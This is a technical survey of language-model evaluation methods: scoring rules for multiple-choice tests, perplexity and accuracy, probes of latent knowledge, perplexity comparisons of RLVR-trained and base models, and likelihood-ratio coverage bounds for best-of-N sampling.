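| Benchmark | Plain probability | Length-normalised | Corrected for prior frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
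| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The same model's score on OpenBookQA ranges from 33% to 58% across the columns, so anyone who claims that a model recognises right answers has to specify the scoring rule. A tester who picks the rule after seeing the results will overstate the skill.

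It is less clear that the correction works by removing competition between wordings. Holtzman and colleagues tested this on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. They reversed the questions so that the model predicted one fixed sentence after each candidate answer, which leaves no competing wordings. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of plain probability, reversing the questions should have clearly raised it. Across their eight models, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on average, and for the largest model it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Awkward phrasing in the reversed questions may have hidden a larger gain, but the correction may also help for another reason, such as discounting stock phrases.

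Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) show in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that competition cannot have changed the choice if the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. With 0.55 for "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 for "puddle", the gap is 0.20 and only 0.10 is left outside the list, so "puddle" would still lose if all of that 0.10 belonged to its synonyms. In the earlier example with a right answer at 0.0001, nearly all the probability is outside the list, so this check cannot rule out an effect of competition.

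Showing the options in the prompt moves probability onto them. When the prompt also included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers from models trained to follow instructions. But this prompt reduced the accuracy of some models trained only to predict text. For models that benefited from seeing the options, correcting for prior frequency generally made results worse.

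### Smooth probabilities and sudden jumps in accuracy

Several papers in the early 2020s reported emergent abilities, meaning that benchmark scores changed unpredictably as models grew. In 2023, some researchers replied that such changes can come from the choice of metric and from too few test samples. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which some of the same researchers co-wrote, recalls this reply. For example, if the probability of the right option on a multiple-choice question rises from 0.10 to 0.20 to 0.30 over three model sizes, while the most likely wrong option stays at 0.25, the probability rises steadily but the scores are 0, 0 and 1.

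If the rival rises to 0.35 as well, the score stays at zero. In their 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues identify this as a major reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. They scored five families of models on twelve benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely the score followed the amount of computation used in training. On the harder part of ARC, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the right option. When they divided the right option's probability by the total probability of the listed options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only 40% of the questions, and for even fewer when the score was accuracy. To forecast accuracy, a researcher has to predict the probabilities of specific wrong answers as well as the right one.

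A sudden jump in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a skill appeared suddenly. It is also risky to infer that a skill is growing gradually from a steady rise in the right option's probability, since the model may only have learned what answers to such questions look like. If the wrong options' probabilities rise just as much, the model has not become any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

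### Low perplexity on a text the model gets wrong

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that a model can give a correct text excellent perplexity and still fail to produce it. Their example is copying a string of bits. Suppose a Transformer, the standard design for language models, confidently copies every initial stretch of some endless string. Under assumptions that hold for most current ways of encoding position, changing one bit of a long enough input barely alters the model's predictions. The model therefore writes the original bit instead of the changed one. In the correct copy, only the changed bit has a low probability, and its effect on perplexity shrinks towards zero as the string grows.

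They tested this on a small Transformer trained to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, a general language model, using a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the second string correctly collapsed, while the two perplexities converged. The results for Gemma were noisy.

A comparison with the wrong copy would reveal the failure. Suppose the model gives each of the first 999 bits a probability of 0.999, but gives the correct last bit only 0.01 and the wrong one 0.99. The correct copy then has a nearly perfect perplexity of 1.006, even though the wrong copy is 99 times as probable.

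Their other argument is about confidence and does not depend on averaging over long texts. If a model always gives its chosen answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 1 − γ, and is right a share a of the time, then its average loss is:

loss = −a × log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) × log γ

A model that is right 70% of the time with 70% confidence has a loss of 0.61, while one that is right 80% of the time with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.93. The less accurate model therefore has the lower perplexity.

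Veličković and colleagues looked for the effect in a model that learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They trained it for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings within that length, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so lower loss went with higher accuracy. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. Ranking the two possible answers avoids this problem because the result depends only on which answer the model gives a higher probability, regardless of how confident it is.

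### Answers that a probe ranks first but the model never writes

The most detailed study of recognition without production is *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025). It tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. The answers are hard to guess, and each question has only one correct answer, though it may be worded in several ways.

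For each question, the researchers collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and added the dataset's answer if it was missing. Another language model judged which answers were correct, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand. They then calculated K for each question using one phrasing, although the full definition averages K over different phrasings. K* is 1 if the correct answer ranks higher in every pair, and 0 otherwise.

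They compared four ways of scoring an answer:

- P(a|q), the probability that the model writes answer a to question q.
- The same probability, normalised for length.
- P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when a prompt shows it the question and the answer and asks for a verdict.
- A probe, which is a linear classifier that reads the model's internal states as it processes the question and answer, and estimates whether the answer is correct.

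The first three use only the model's output probabilities. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores for four of the six candidates were:

| Score | Volvo Buses (right) | Volvo (right) | BMW (wrong) | BMW Group (wrong) | Pairs won, all candidates |
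|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(a\|q) | about 0 | 0.012 | 0.761 | 0.001 | 3 of 8 |
| Length-normalised | 0.001 | 0.110 | 0.873 | 0.114 | 2 of 8 |
| P(True) | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.941 | 0.980 | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 0.465 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 8 of 8 |

The probe gave even the best answer less than a 50% chance of being correct, but its order was perfect.

In all twelve combinations of model and question type, the probe's average K was higher than that of any output score. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best output score, so the models were better at judging answers than at writing them even when measured only by their outputs.

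For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the candidates for these questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate in 9% of all questions. The share was 7.2% under a stricter count that also required P(a|q), the model's probability of the answer given the question, to be below 1%.

This finding depends on the probe. Under P(a|q), adding the missing answer never raised the share of questions with a perfect ranking, and sometimes lowered it. This is almost inevitable, because an answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples normally has a lower probability than the wrong answers that do. The result also doesn't show that the model could never write these answers, because an answer it writes once in several thousand attempts could be missing from 1,000 samples.

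### What the probe may have learned

A probe is itself trained, so its success may reflect what it learned rather than what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues give good reason to doubt this for factual questions. They removed overlapping questions from the training set, and a linear classifier can hardly work out who published a particular record from examples about other records. The probe also avoided the shortcut of simply preferring likely answers, which it could have learned because the right answers in its training set were the model's own greedy choices. A probe that used this shortcut would have ranked right answers the model never sampled near the bottom.

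The probe could still have learned what the dataset's answers look like. Every right answer in its training set matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which can produce odd text. The added answers also had the dataset's wording. To test for this, a researcher could train a probe on the candidate answers without the questions and see how well it ranks them.

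Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) ran this kind of control on a different task in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They showed models a set of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a probe trained on other logical structures scored the valid conclusion higher in 96% of valid–invalid pairs.

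Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was already in the output probabilities. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked 89% of the pairs correctly, but "yes" scored higher on every trial. Moving the threshold between yes and no, without changing the model, raised accuracy to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly by shifting the scores towards "no", and left their order largely unchanged. The probe's advantage in ranking shrank from 7.6 percentage points in the smallest model to 0.8 in one with 8 billion parameters.

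This explanation doesn't apply to the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*. K compares answers to the same question, so a bias that raises every answer's score equally doesn't change K. A misplaced threshold could explain why a model labels a wrong answer correct, but not why it ranks the wrong answer above the right one.

The controls are a more serious challenge, because a probe given only the conclusions, without the premises, still ranked 82% of the pairs correctly, against 96% with the premises. When the wrong conclusion was made by adding a negation, the probe ranked 93% correctly without the premises, presumably because the negated sentences were implausible in themselves. When the wrong conclusion only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, accuracy was 59% without the premises and 92% with them. Some of the signal therefore came from checking the logic, but how much depended heavily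 on the choice of wrong answers.

Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites a similar result, in which predictors trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as probes of the particular model. Such a predictor may be detecting which questions are hard rather than which answers are right. *Inside-Out* avoids this problem by ranking candidate answers to the same question. Both *Inside-Out* and the logic experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters, so neither shows how large the gap is in much larger models.

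### From recognising to producing

Checking an answer can take much less skill than finding it. A model can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication, but it needs a search or a trick to find the factors of 8,051. Ranking the right answer first may take even less. If the wrong answer is 81 × 99, the model only has to check the last digit, since that product ends in 9. A wrong answer such as 87 × 93 = 8,091 would be a better test because it also ends in 1.

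Only a ranking of every possible answer by P(a|q) gives direct evidence about what the model can produce. If the right answer ranks first, it is the model's most probable output, and a thorough enough search for the most probable text would find it. A test with a few listed rivals does not show that the right answer is the most probable output. A ranking by P(True) or a probe does not show this even if it includes every possible answer, since neither score is the probability of writing the answer.

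A reasonable reply is that recognition becomes production if the model writes many candidates and a scorer picks the best. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with their 1,000 samples per question:

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Highest P(a\|q) among the samples | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score among the samples | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the dataset's answer added if missing | 32.0% |
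| A perfect judge choosing among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe gained 2.5 points over greedy decoding when it chose among answers the model had written, and 10.8 points when the researchers supplied the missing correct answers. Most of the larger gain therefore depended on answers the model had not written. The perfect judge's score shows that the model also wrote correct answers that the probe did not pick, though some of these were probably lucky guesses.

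How far this applies to mathematical reasoning is uncertain. The answers in *Inside-Out* were names, which a model mostly has to recall, whereas it can work out the solution to a mathematics problem in steps. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that a model's internal states before it answers predict its success less well in mathematics than in trivia. If the gap does exist in mathematics, it limits RLVR as it limits choosing among samples. RLVR rewards only attempts that the model makes, so a correct solution that the model would rank above wrong ones but never writes earns no reward.

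## Perplexity of one model's correct traces under another

A model trained with RLVR often solves problems that its base model usually fails. To measure how unlikely the base model is to produce these solutions, a tester can sample traces from the trained model and compute their perplexity under the base model. We might expect these traces to have higher perplexity than the base model's own traces if training taught a new way of reasoning, and similar perplexity if training only made existing solutions more common.

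Neither expectation is reliable, because the base model might almost never write a particular trace even if its perplexity is low, and unusual wording alone can make a trace's perplexity high.

### The trained model's traces under the base model

Yue and colleagues ran this test on two randomly chosen AIME 2024 problems. For each problem, they sampled 16 responses from Qwen2.5-7B, the base model, and 16 from a version of it trained with RLVR. They then computed the perplexity of these responses under the base model, along with that of eight responses per problem from OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The perplexities of the RLVR-trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model is highly likely to generate such responses, and that RLVR added no new reasoning paths.

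Two competition problems are very few for such a general conclusion. The comparison is also questionable because the paper doesn't mention filtering responses for correctness. Many of the base model's responses are presumably wrong, and wrong responses may have higher perplexity because they are rambling or contradictory. The trained model's responses could then look unusually predictable just because more of them are correct.

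An idealised account of RLVR suggests a better comparison. Many RLVR methods reward correct answers but penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, give the distribution that best balances the two:

P_trained(y | x) ∝ P_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here r is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies the probability of every correct trace by the same factor, so they keep their relative probabilities. If RLVR worked exactly like this, the trained model's correct traces would have the same range of perplexities under the base model as the base model's own correct traces. A lower range would mean training had concentrated on the most predictable solutions, and a higher range would mean it had favoured unusual ones.

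Real training departs from this formula, and some methods drop the penalty. Still, the formula shows that a tester should compare correct traces with other correct traces. Otherwise, the tester could mistake a change in the share of correct traces for a change in how the model reasons.

### Why a predictable trace may still be out of reach

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. A run of 1,000 heads has a perplexity of 1.11 per toss, the lowest of any sequence of 1,000 tosses. A typical sequence has a perplexity of 1.38. Yet the chance of getting 1,000 heads is only about 2 in 10^46. Each typical sequence is even less probable, but there are so many of them that one nearly always occurs.

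Something similar can happen with a trained model's traces. If sampling and scoring use the same settings, their average loss under the base model has two parts:

average loss under the base model = trained model's entropy + divergence from the base model

The entropy is the trained model's average loss on its own traces. The divergence, which is never negative, is the average amount by which the trained model's log-probability for those traces exceeds the base model's. Training can lower the entropy by making the model more consistent, and this can hide a large divergence.

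Figures that Yue and colleagues report for AMC 2023, another set of competition problems, show how large this effect could be. At a temperature of 0.6, the base model's entropy was about 0.47, presumably in nats per token, while the trained model's was 0.22. If the divergence were 0.20 nats per token, the trained model's traces would have an average loss of 0.42 under the base model, still below the 0.47 of the base model's own traces. But over 1,000 tokens, the divergence would add up to 200 nats, so the trained model would give a typical trace about 10^87 times the probability that the base model gives it. A tester who looked only at perplexity would conclude that the base model could easily have written these traces, but comparing the two models' probabilities for the same trace would reveal the difference.

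The divergence of 0.20 is hypothetical, and the true value may be much smaller. A low perplexity under the base model is compatible with either a small or a very large change in what the model writes.

The pattern that Yue and colleagues found should not hold for every trained model. Wu and colleagues report that training raised the average entropy per token from 0.44 to 0.52 in ProRL, the small trained model from their matched counts, and from 0.18 to 0.29 in DAPO-32B, a larger one. Since the divergence between the two models can't be negative, ProRL's traces should have an average loss of at least 0.52 under its base model, compared with 0.44 for the base model's own traces. This assumes that the entropies describe the distributions the models sampled from. By the reasoning of the original test, the higher loss would suggest that ProRL had learned something new, but it might only reflect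 more varied wording.

### One decisive step in a long trace

As with reference solutions, averaging can hide the step that made a problem hard, especially in a long trace. In a 2,000-token trace with a perplexity of 1.2, one additional token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 0.7%. Ten such tokens would raise it to just 1.28, but would make the trace 10^60 times less probable.

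A trained model's traces could therefore consist almost entirely of text to which the base model assigns high probability, such as restating the problem, expanding brackets and checking sums, and still depend on one step that the base model almost never generates.

Top-p sampling, which Yue and colleagues used, can cut an improbable token's probability to zero, so the base model can't produce a trace that depends on it. A tester can check for this by counting the tokens in each trace that the base model's top-p filter would have discarded. A discarded token doesn't prove that the idea is out of reach, since the base model may have another way to express it, but it shows where to look more closely.

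### How perplexity changes during training

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity in both directions throughout RLVR. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on DeepScaleR. To measure perplexity, they sampled 16 traces per problem from MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Minerva.

As training went on, new traces became more predictable to the base model, which agrees with what Yue and colleagues found at the end of training. Meanwhile, the base model's original traces, including the correct ones, became less predictable to the trained model. So besides shifting probability from bad solutions to good ones, training made the model less likely to write correct solutions that it used to write.

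Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to learning from the model's own samples. A correct trace can earn a reward only if the model writes it, so training reinforces each correct trace, on average, in proportion to its current probability. If one correct trace has a probability of 0.1 and another has 0.001, the first will be written and reinforced 100 times as often.

The effect also appeared in a simple simulation with 50 possible actions, two of which earned a reward. When one rewarded action started out much more probable than the other, training on the model's own choices increasingly favoured it. Training instead on supplied examples of both rewarded actions made them equally probable within ten updates.

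Training on one problem can also reduce the probability of a correct solution to another. For a small update on trace y to problem x, Nguyen and colleagues approximate the change in the log-probability of trace y′ to problem x′ as:

change in log P(y′ | x′) ≈ η × A(x, y) × K

η is the learning rate, and A is positive if the model treats y as better than its usual attempts. K is the dot product of two gradients, which are the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make each trace more probable. If the directions agree, reinforcing y also makes y′ more probable. If they conflict, it makes y′ less probable.

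To measure this, they collected four responses from the base model to each training problem and tracked the log-likelihood of the correct ones, which fell during training. On the test problems, they compared pairs of checkpoints and found that pairs with a larger fall in the likelihood of previous correct solutions also had a larger fall in pass@128. This is some evidence that the likelihood of old traces is informative about the range of problems a model can solve. But both quantities tend to fall during training, so checkpoints further apart would show larger changes in both even if neither caused the other. A stronger test would compare different training runs after the same number of updates.

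Nguyen and colleagues also divided problems by whether RLVR had raised or lowered the model's success rate on them. The base model's correct solutions already had relatively low perplexity on problems where the success rate rose, and higher perplexity on those where it fell. This suggests that perplexity can help predict which problems will benefit from training. On AIME, however, each group contained only three problems, because the researchers picked those with the largest changes.

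Qwen2.5-Math models show why a rise in perplexity is hard to interpret. They solve some problems by writing Python code and others in ordinary prose. On Minerva, code had the higher success rate at first, but the model gradually stopped using it during training. Prose had worked better on the training problems, so Nguyen and colleagues think the model learned to prefer it there and carried that preference over to Minerva.

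After such a change, an old solution in code will have a low probability under the trained model. The model may have become worse at solving problems with code, or it may only have become less likely to start with code. The difference matters for latent skill, because a prompt asking for code could bring back a preference but not a lost ability. The probabilities of individual tokens would help distinguish these cases. If only the preference has changed, the improbable tokens should cluster where the code begins, and the rest of the program should still be easy to predict.

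### Traces from two stronger models

Another version of the test uses traces from outside models. Wu and colleagues scored traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, under both ProRL and its base model. They grouped the problems by which of the two small models had solved them. Each cell below gives the perplexity under the base model, then under ProRL. OlympiadBench is a collection of olympiad-level problems.

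| Solved by | Traces from | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.24 → 1.39 | 1.39 → 1.70 | 1.17 → 1.25 |
| Base model only | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 → 2.12 | 1.54 → 1.98 | 1.51 → 1.83 |
| ProRL only | DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | 1.41 → 1.28 |
| ProRL only | Claude Sonnet 4 | – | – | 1.65 → 1.38 |
| Neither | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.82 → 2.20 | 1.75 → 2.15 | 1.62 → 1.94 |
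| Neither | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.76 → 14.91 | 6.05 → 9.76 | 5.98 → 9.55 |

Perplexity fell on the problems that only ProRL had solved and rose everywhere else, including on those that only the base model had solved. Wu and colleagues link the newly observed successes to the greater likelihood of the supplied traces. A fall from 1.65 to 1.38 would make a 1,000-token trace about 10^77 times as probable.

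This is still weak evidence of a new skill because the groups are very small. If they match the paper's counts for the first version of ProRL, the drops in perplexity on OlympiadBench come from three problems, and the rise from 8.76 to 14.91 comes from two. The match is uncertain because those counts include two newly solved AIME 2025 problems for which the perplexity comparison has no entry.

The rises are harder to interpret than the falls. Perplexity also rose on problems that neither model had solved, where the trained model had no observed success to lose. ProRL may simply have moved away from the style of both outside models during training. The comparison leaves out problems that both models solved. If perplexity also rose on those, a rise would not be a sign of lost ability.

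Perplexity also doesn't reliably separate the problems a model can solve from those it can't. Under ProRL, the DeepSeek-R1 traces have a higher perplexity on the OlympiadBench problems that ProRL newly solved (1.28) than on the ones it failed (1.25), which is the wrong order. The Claude traces have the right order, with 1.38 on the newly solved problems and 1.83 on the failed ones. Under the base model, Claude traces have a perplexity of 1.70 on AIME 2024 problems that the base model solved and 1.65 on OlympiadBench problems that it failed, so no single cut-off works for all of these cases.

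### Familiar style and unfamiliar reasoning

On the AIME 2024 problems that neither small model solved, the base model gives the Claude traces a perplexity of 8.76 and the DeepSeek-R1 traces a perplexity of only 1.82. The base model's inability to solve these problems can't explain the difference, because both sets of traces are for the same problems.

Familiarity is a likely explanation. The base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so it has seen a lot of DeepSeek-R1's phrasing, layout and way of checking its work. It can predict these well even when it could not have found the solution.

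A fixed penalty for unfamiliar style doesn't explain everything, though. On AIME 2024 problems that only the base model solved, its average loss was about 0.32 nats per token higher on the Claude traces than on the DeepSeek-R1 traces. On the problems that neither model solved, the gap was 1.57 nats. Claude's style might change on harder problems, perhaps becoming terser, with fewer routine tokens to lower the average. The Claude traces might also contain steps that are improbable under the base model for reasons other than style, while DeepSeek-R1's habitual phrasing masks similar steps in its own traces. With so few problems, one or two odd traces could account for much of the difference. Some traces from the stronger models may also be wrong, in which case their perplexity would not show whether the base model has access to a correct solution.

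High perplexity on its own is therefore poor evidence that a trace contains a new skill. Lee and colleagues similarly observe that a token's surprisal, or negative log-probability, mainly reflects rare phrasing and unusual numerical expressions, and can be high even when a trace only paraphrases the same reasoning. They consider entropy a better sign of where the solution could branch, though it also rises where the model could merely restate the problem in different ways.

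Their training experiments give some support to this distinction. They changed RLVR to encourage exploration either where tokens had high surprisal or where the model's next-token entropy was high. These are the averages over three sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO, a standard RLVR method | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO with exploration by surprisal | 25.2% | 71.8% |
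| GRPO with exploration by entropy | 28.4% | 72.9% |

Exploration by entropy did better on both measures, but on some benchmarks the differences at 256 attempts were small compared with the variation between runs.

Lee and colleagues also looked for changes in method directly, using keywords to estimate how often correct AIME solutions used proof by contradiction. The share was 0.7% before RLVR, 0.8% after GRPO and 3.3% after GRPO with exploration by entropy. A keyword search is crude, but it detects shifts between recognisable methods, which perplexity doesn't. Since the model already used proof by contradiction occasionally, the result shows that a rare method became more common, rather than that a new one appeared.

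### Controls for a sound comparison

Wrong traces are the most important control, because they show how much of a change in perplexity has nothing to do with correctness. For each correct trace y⁺, the tester needs a wrong trace y⁻ to the same problem, in a similar style. Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token. The tester then calculates:

D = [ℓ_trained(y⁺) − ℓ_base(y⁺)] − [ℓ_trained(y⁻) − ℓ_base(y⁻)]

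A positive D means that training raised the probability of the correct trace relative to the wrong one. Suppose the correct trace's loss rises from 0.50 to 0.60 nats per token, and the wrong trace's loss rises from 0.45 to 0.80. Then D is 0.25, and the correct trace has the lower loss under the trained model, though it had the higher loss under the base model. The correct trace's perplexity still rises from 1.65 to 1.82, which could be mistaken for a lost skill if measured alone. The rise in both losses may only reflect a change of style.

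*AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) uses essentially the same quantity as part of a training objective. The method samples several attempts at each problem, pairs higher-reward attempts with lower-reward ones, and trains the model to increase D. After this training, the model's own training attempts are a poor test of what it has learned, because the training directly optimised their scores. The tester should use new problems and traces from another source.

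Paraphrases help separate wording from reasoning. A third model can rewrite the traces from the base and trained models in one common style, keeping every step. If paraphrases of the same solution range in perplexity from 1.3 to 1.7, a difference between 1.38 and 1.65 is not evidence of different reasoning. Someone has to check the rewritten traces, because the third model may correct a mistake or fill in a missing step.

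A tester should also control for trace length, because RLVR can change it substantially. Wu and colleagues report that the average response shrank from 10,422 to 6,479 tokens in ProRL but grew from 1,426 to 4,989 in DAPO-32B. Suppose a 1,000-token solution has an average loss of 0.5 nats per token, and the model then adds 1,000 tokens of routine checking at 0.1 nats. The perplexity falls from 1.65 to 1.35, although the solution has not changed and the longer trace is less probable as a whole. Comparing traces of similar length reduces this problem, but a tester should also compare similar parts of each trace, since one model's trace may be mostly solution and another's mostly checking.

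To find where the models differ, the tester subtracts the base model's log-probability from the trained model's at every token and looks at the largest gaps. As with a reference solution, gaps in stock phrases matter less than a gap where the trace chooses a substitution that makes the problem easy. The base model's own correct traces also contain some improbable tokens, so the tester needs to know how large such gaps usually are before treating one as unusual.

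Swapping tokens would test whether those gaps matter. The base model writes a solution, but at a few points where the two models strongly disagree, a program inserts the trained model's token and the base model continues from there. Suppose three such swaps raise the success rate from 2% to 60%, while three swaps at random points leave it near 2%. Then most of the trained model's advantage depends on those few tokens, and the base model can carry out the rest of the solution. The base model's probabilities for the inserted tokens indicate how likely it was to produce them without help. If each has a probability of 5%, it would produce all three about once in 8,000 attempts. If each has a probability of one in a million, it would do so about once in 10^18 attempts, even though three such tokens would barely change the perplexity of a long trace.

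## Likelihood ratios, coverage and very small success probabilities

Suppose a trained model writes a correct trace that has a log-probability of −400 under the base model. The base model would need about 10^174 attempts, on average, to write exactly this trace. But the trace's log-probability under the trained model may be −395, so the trained model was also extremely unlikely to write it.

A fairer test compares the two models' probabilities for the same trace. The likelihood ratio divides the probability from the expert, meaning the model that wrote the trace, by the probability from the tested model. Its log is a simple difference:

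log ratio = log P_expert(y | x) − log P_tested(y | x)

In this example the log ratio is 5, so the expert was about 148 (e^5) times as likely as the other model to write the trace. Arbitrary choices of wording mostly cancel out, because if both models are evenly split between the options, the choice lowers both log-probabilities by the same amount.

We can also use ratios to put a lower bound on the tested model's success probability. Suppose the expert solves a problem 80% of the time, and no correct trace has a ratio above 148. The tested model then gives each correct trace at least 1/148 of the expert's probability, so its success probability is at least 0.8/148, or 0.54%. In practice some correct traces will have much higher ratios, and the tester needs to know how many.

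### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile as the share of an expert's traces that the expert makes at least N times as probable as the tested model does:

Cov_N = share of expert traces with P_expert(y | x) / P_tested(y | x) ≥ N

Despite the name, a high value is bad, because it measures what the tested model fails to cover. The value never rises as N increases.

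N corresponds roughly to a number of attempts. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N attempts and a scorer keeps the best one. With a right-or-wrong check, this succeeds whenever at least one attempt is correct, so its success rate is pass@N. The paper proves that good coverage is enough for best-of-N sampling to work. If Cov_M is at most one half and the tested model makes at least 2M × log(1/ε) attempts, its best-of-N success rate is at most Cov_M + ε below the expert's single-attempt rate. For example, if the expert solves 80% of problems in one attempt, Cov_100 is 5% and ε is 1%, the tested model will solve at least 74% with 922 attempts per problem.

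A second theorem gives a lower bound on the shortfall. For any expert, any tested model and any N, there is a task on which the tested model's best-of-N success rate is at least Cov_2N/2 below the expert's success rate. The proof constructs a task whose checker accepts exactly those traces that the expert is at least 2N times as likely to produce as the tested model is. The expert then succeeds with probability Cov_2N per attempt, while the tested model succeeds with probability at most Cov_2N/(2N), so its chance of succeeding at least once in N attempts is at most Cov_2N/2.

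Few real tasks are like this. A mathematics checker, for example, accepts any correct solution, including those unlike the expert's. If the expert writes only in French and the tested model only in English, the ratios will be very large and the coverage very poor, even if both models solve every problem. Good coverage of a successful expert therefore shows that the tested model can succeed too, but the model may also be able to succeed when coverage is poor.

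Chen, Huang and colleagues also define a more forgiving version of coverage that compares the probabilities of final answers. This answer-level coverage is never worse than coverage of whole traces, and it is enough for best-of-N when only the answer matters. It is harder to compute because an answer's probability is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it.

### Two models with the same average log ratio

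The average log ratio over the expert's traces is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the previous section used per token. For whole traces, it limits how bad coverage can be:

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e), for N > e

Because KL is an average, models with the same KL can have very different coverage. For example, model A could have a log ratio of 5 on every expert trace, while model B has a log ratio of 0 on 95% of them and 100 on the other 5%.

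| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 5 | 5 |
| Cov_100 | 100% | 5% |
| Cov_1,000 | 0% | 5% |

The log of 100 is 4.6 and the log of 1,000 is 6.9. At N = 100, model A misses everything, because all its log ratios exceed 4.6, and model B misses 5%. At N = 1,000, A misses nothing, but B still misses 5%, and will until N exceeds about 3 × 10^43. A few hundred more attempts would let A reproduce most of the expert's successes, but would still leave B with almost no chance of reproducing the traces it misses.

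The bound is of little use for these models. At N = 100 the bound on the share of traces missed exceeds 100%, and at N = 1,000 it is 85%. In other cases the bound is almost exact. Suppose an expert gives an unusual answer 5% of the time, the tested model gives it 0.005% of the time, and both otherwise give the usual answer. KL is then 0.297, and the bound at N = 1,000 is 5.02%, compared with a true value of 5%. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for every N of at least 2, so a bound based on KL alone could not be much tighter.

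KL is also a poor guide to how many attempts a model needs. According to the bound, keeping the shortfall below ε takes roughly exp(KL/ε) attempts. For a KL of 5 and a tolerated shortfall of 10%, the bound gives roughly 5 × 10^21 attempts, although A needs only a few hundred. The problem gets worse with longer traces, because small differences per token add up.

A model can have good coverage even if its KL is infinite. Suppose the answer to a question in the training data is "yes" once in 1,000 times and "no" otherwise, and a model estimates these frequencies from 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of the examples is a "yes", in which case the model gives "yes" a probability of zero. KL is then infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.1% for every N ≥ 2.

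The main theorem of *The Coverage Principle* shows that ordinary next-token training tends to produce good coverage of the training data, even when KL is large. If a model makes a training text N times less probable than the true distribution does, it loses log N nats of log-likelihood on that text, so a model that does this often can't have the highest likelihood. The resulting bound on Cov_N does not explicitly depend on text length, and part of it shrinks as N grows. The theorem assumes that some setting of the model matches the data distribution exactly and that training finds the best fit to the examples.

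It also gives no guarantee about skills absent from the data. If 10% of the data's responses to a set of problems are correct, the share of correct responses missed at N can be up to ten times the share of all responses missed at N/10. If only one response in a million is correct, good average coverage of the data is almost no evidence about coverage of the correct ones.

### Coverage and KL in a graph puzzle

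Chen, Huang and colleagues compared KL and coverage on small transformers that learned to find paths through graphs. Each graph had a start node, eight layers of four nodes and a target node. In six of the layers, one node led forward and the rest were dead ends. In the other two, an odd-numbered and an even-numbered node both led forward, so there were four valid paths. The expert always took one of them. When it had a choice, it picked the node whose parity matched the layer's number in 90% of the fine-tuning graphs, and the other node in the remaining 10%. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but learning to do so during fine-tuning was too hard for the model.

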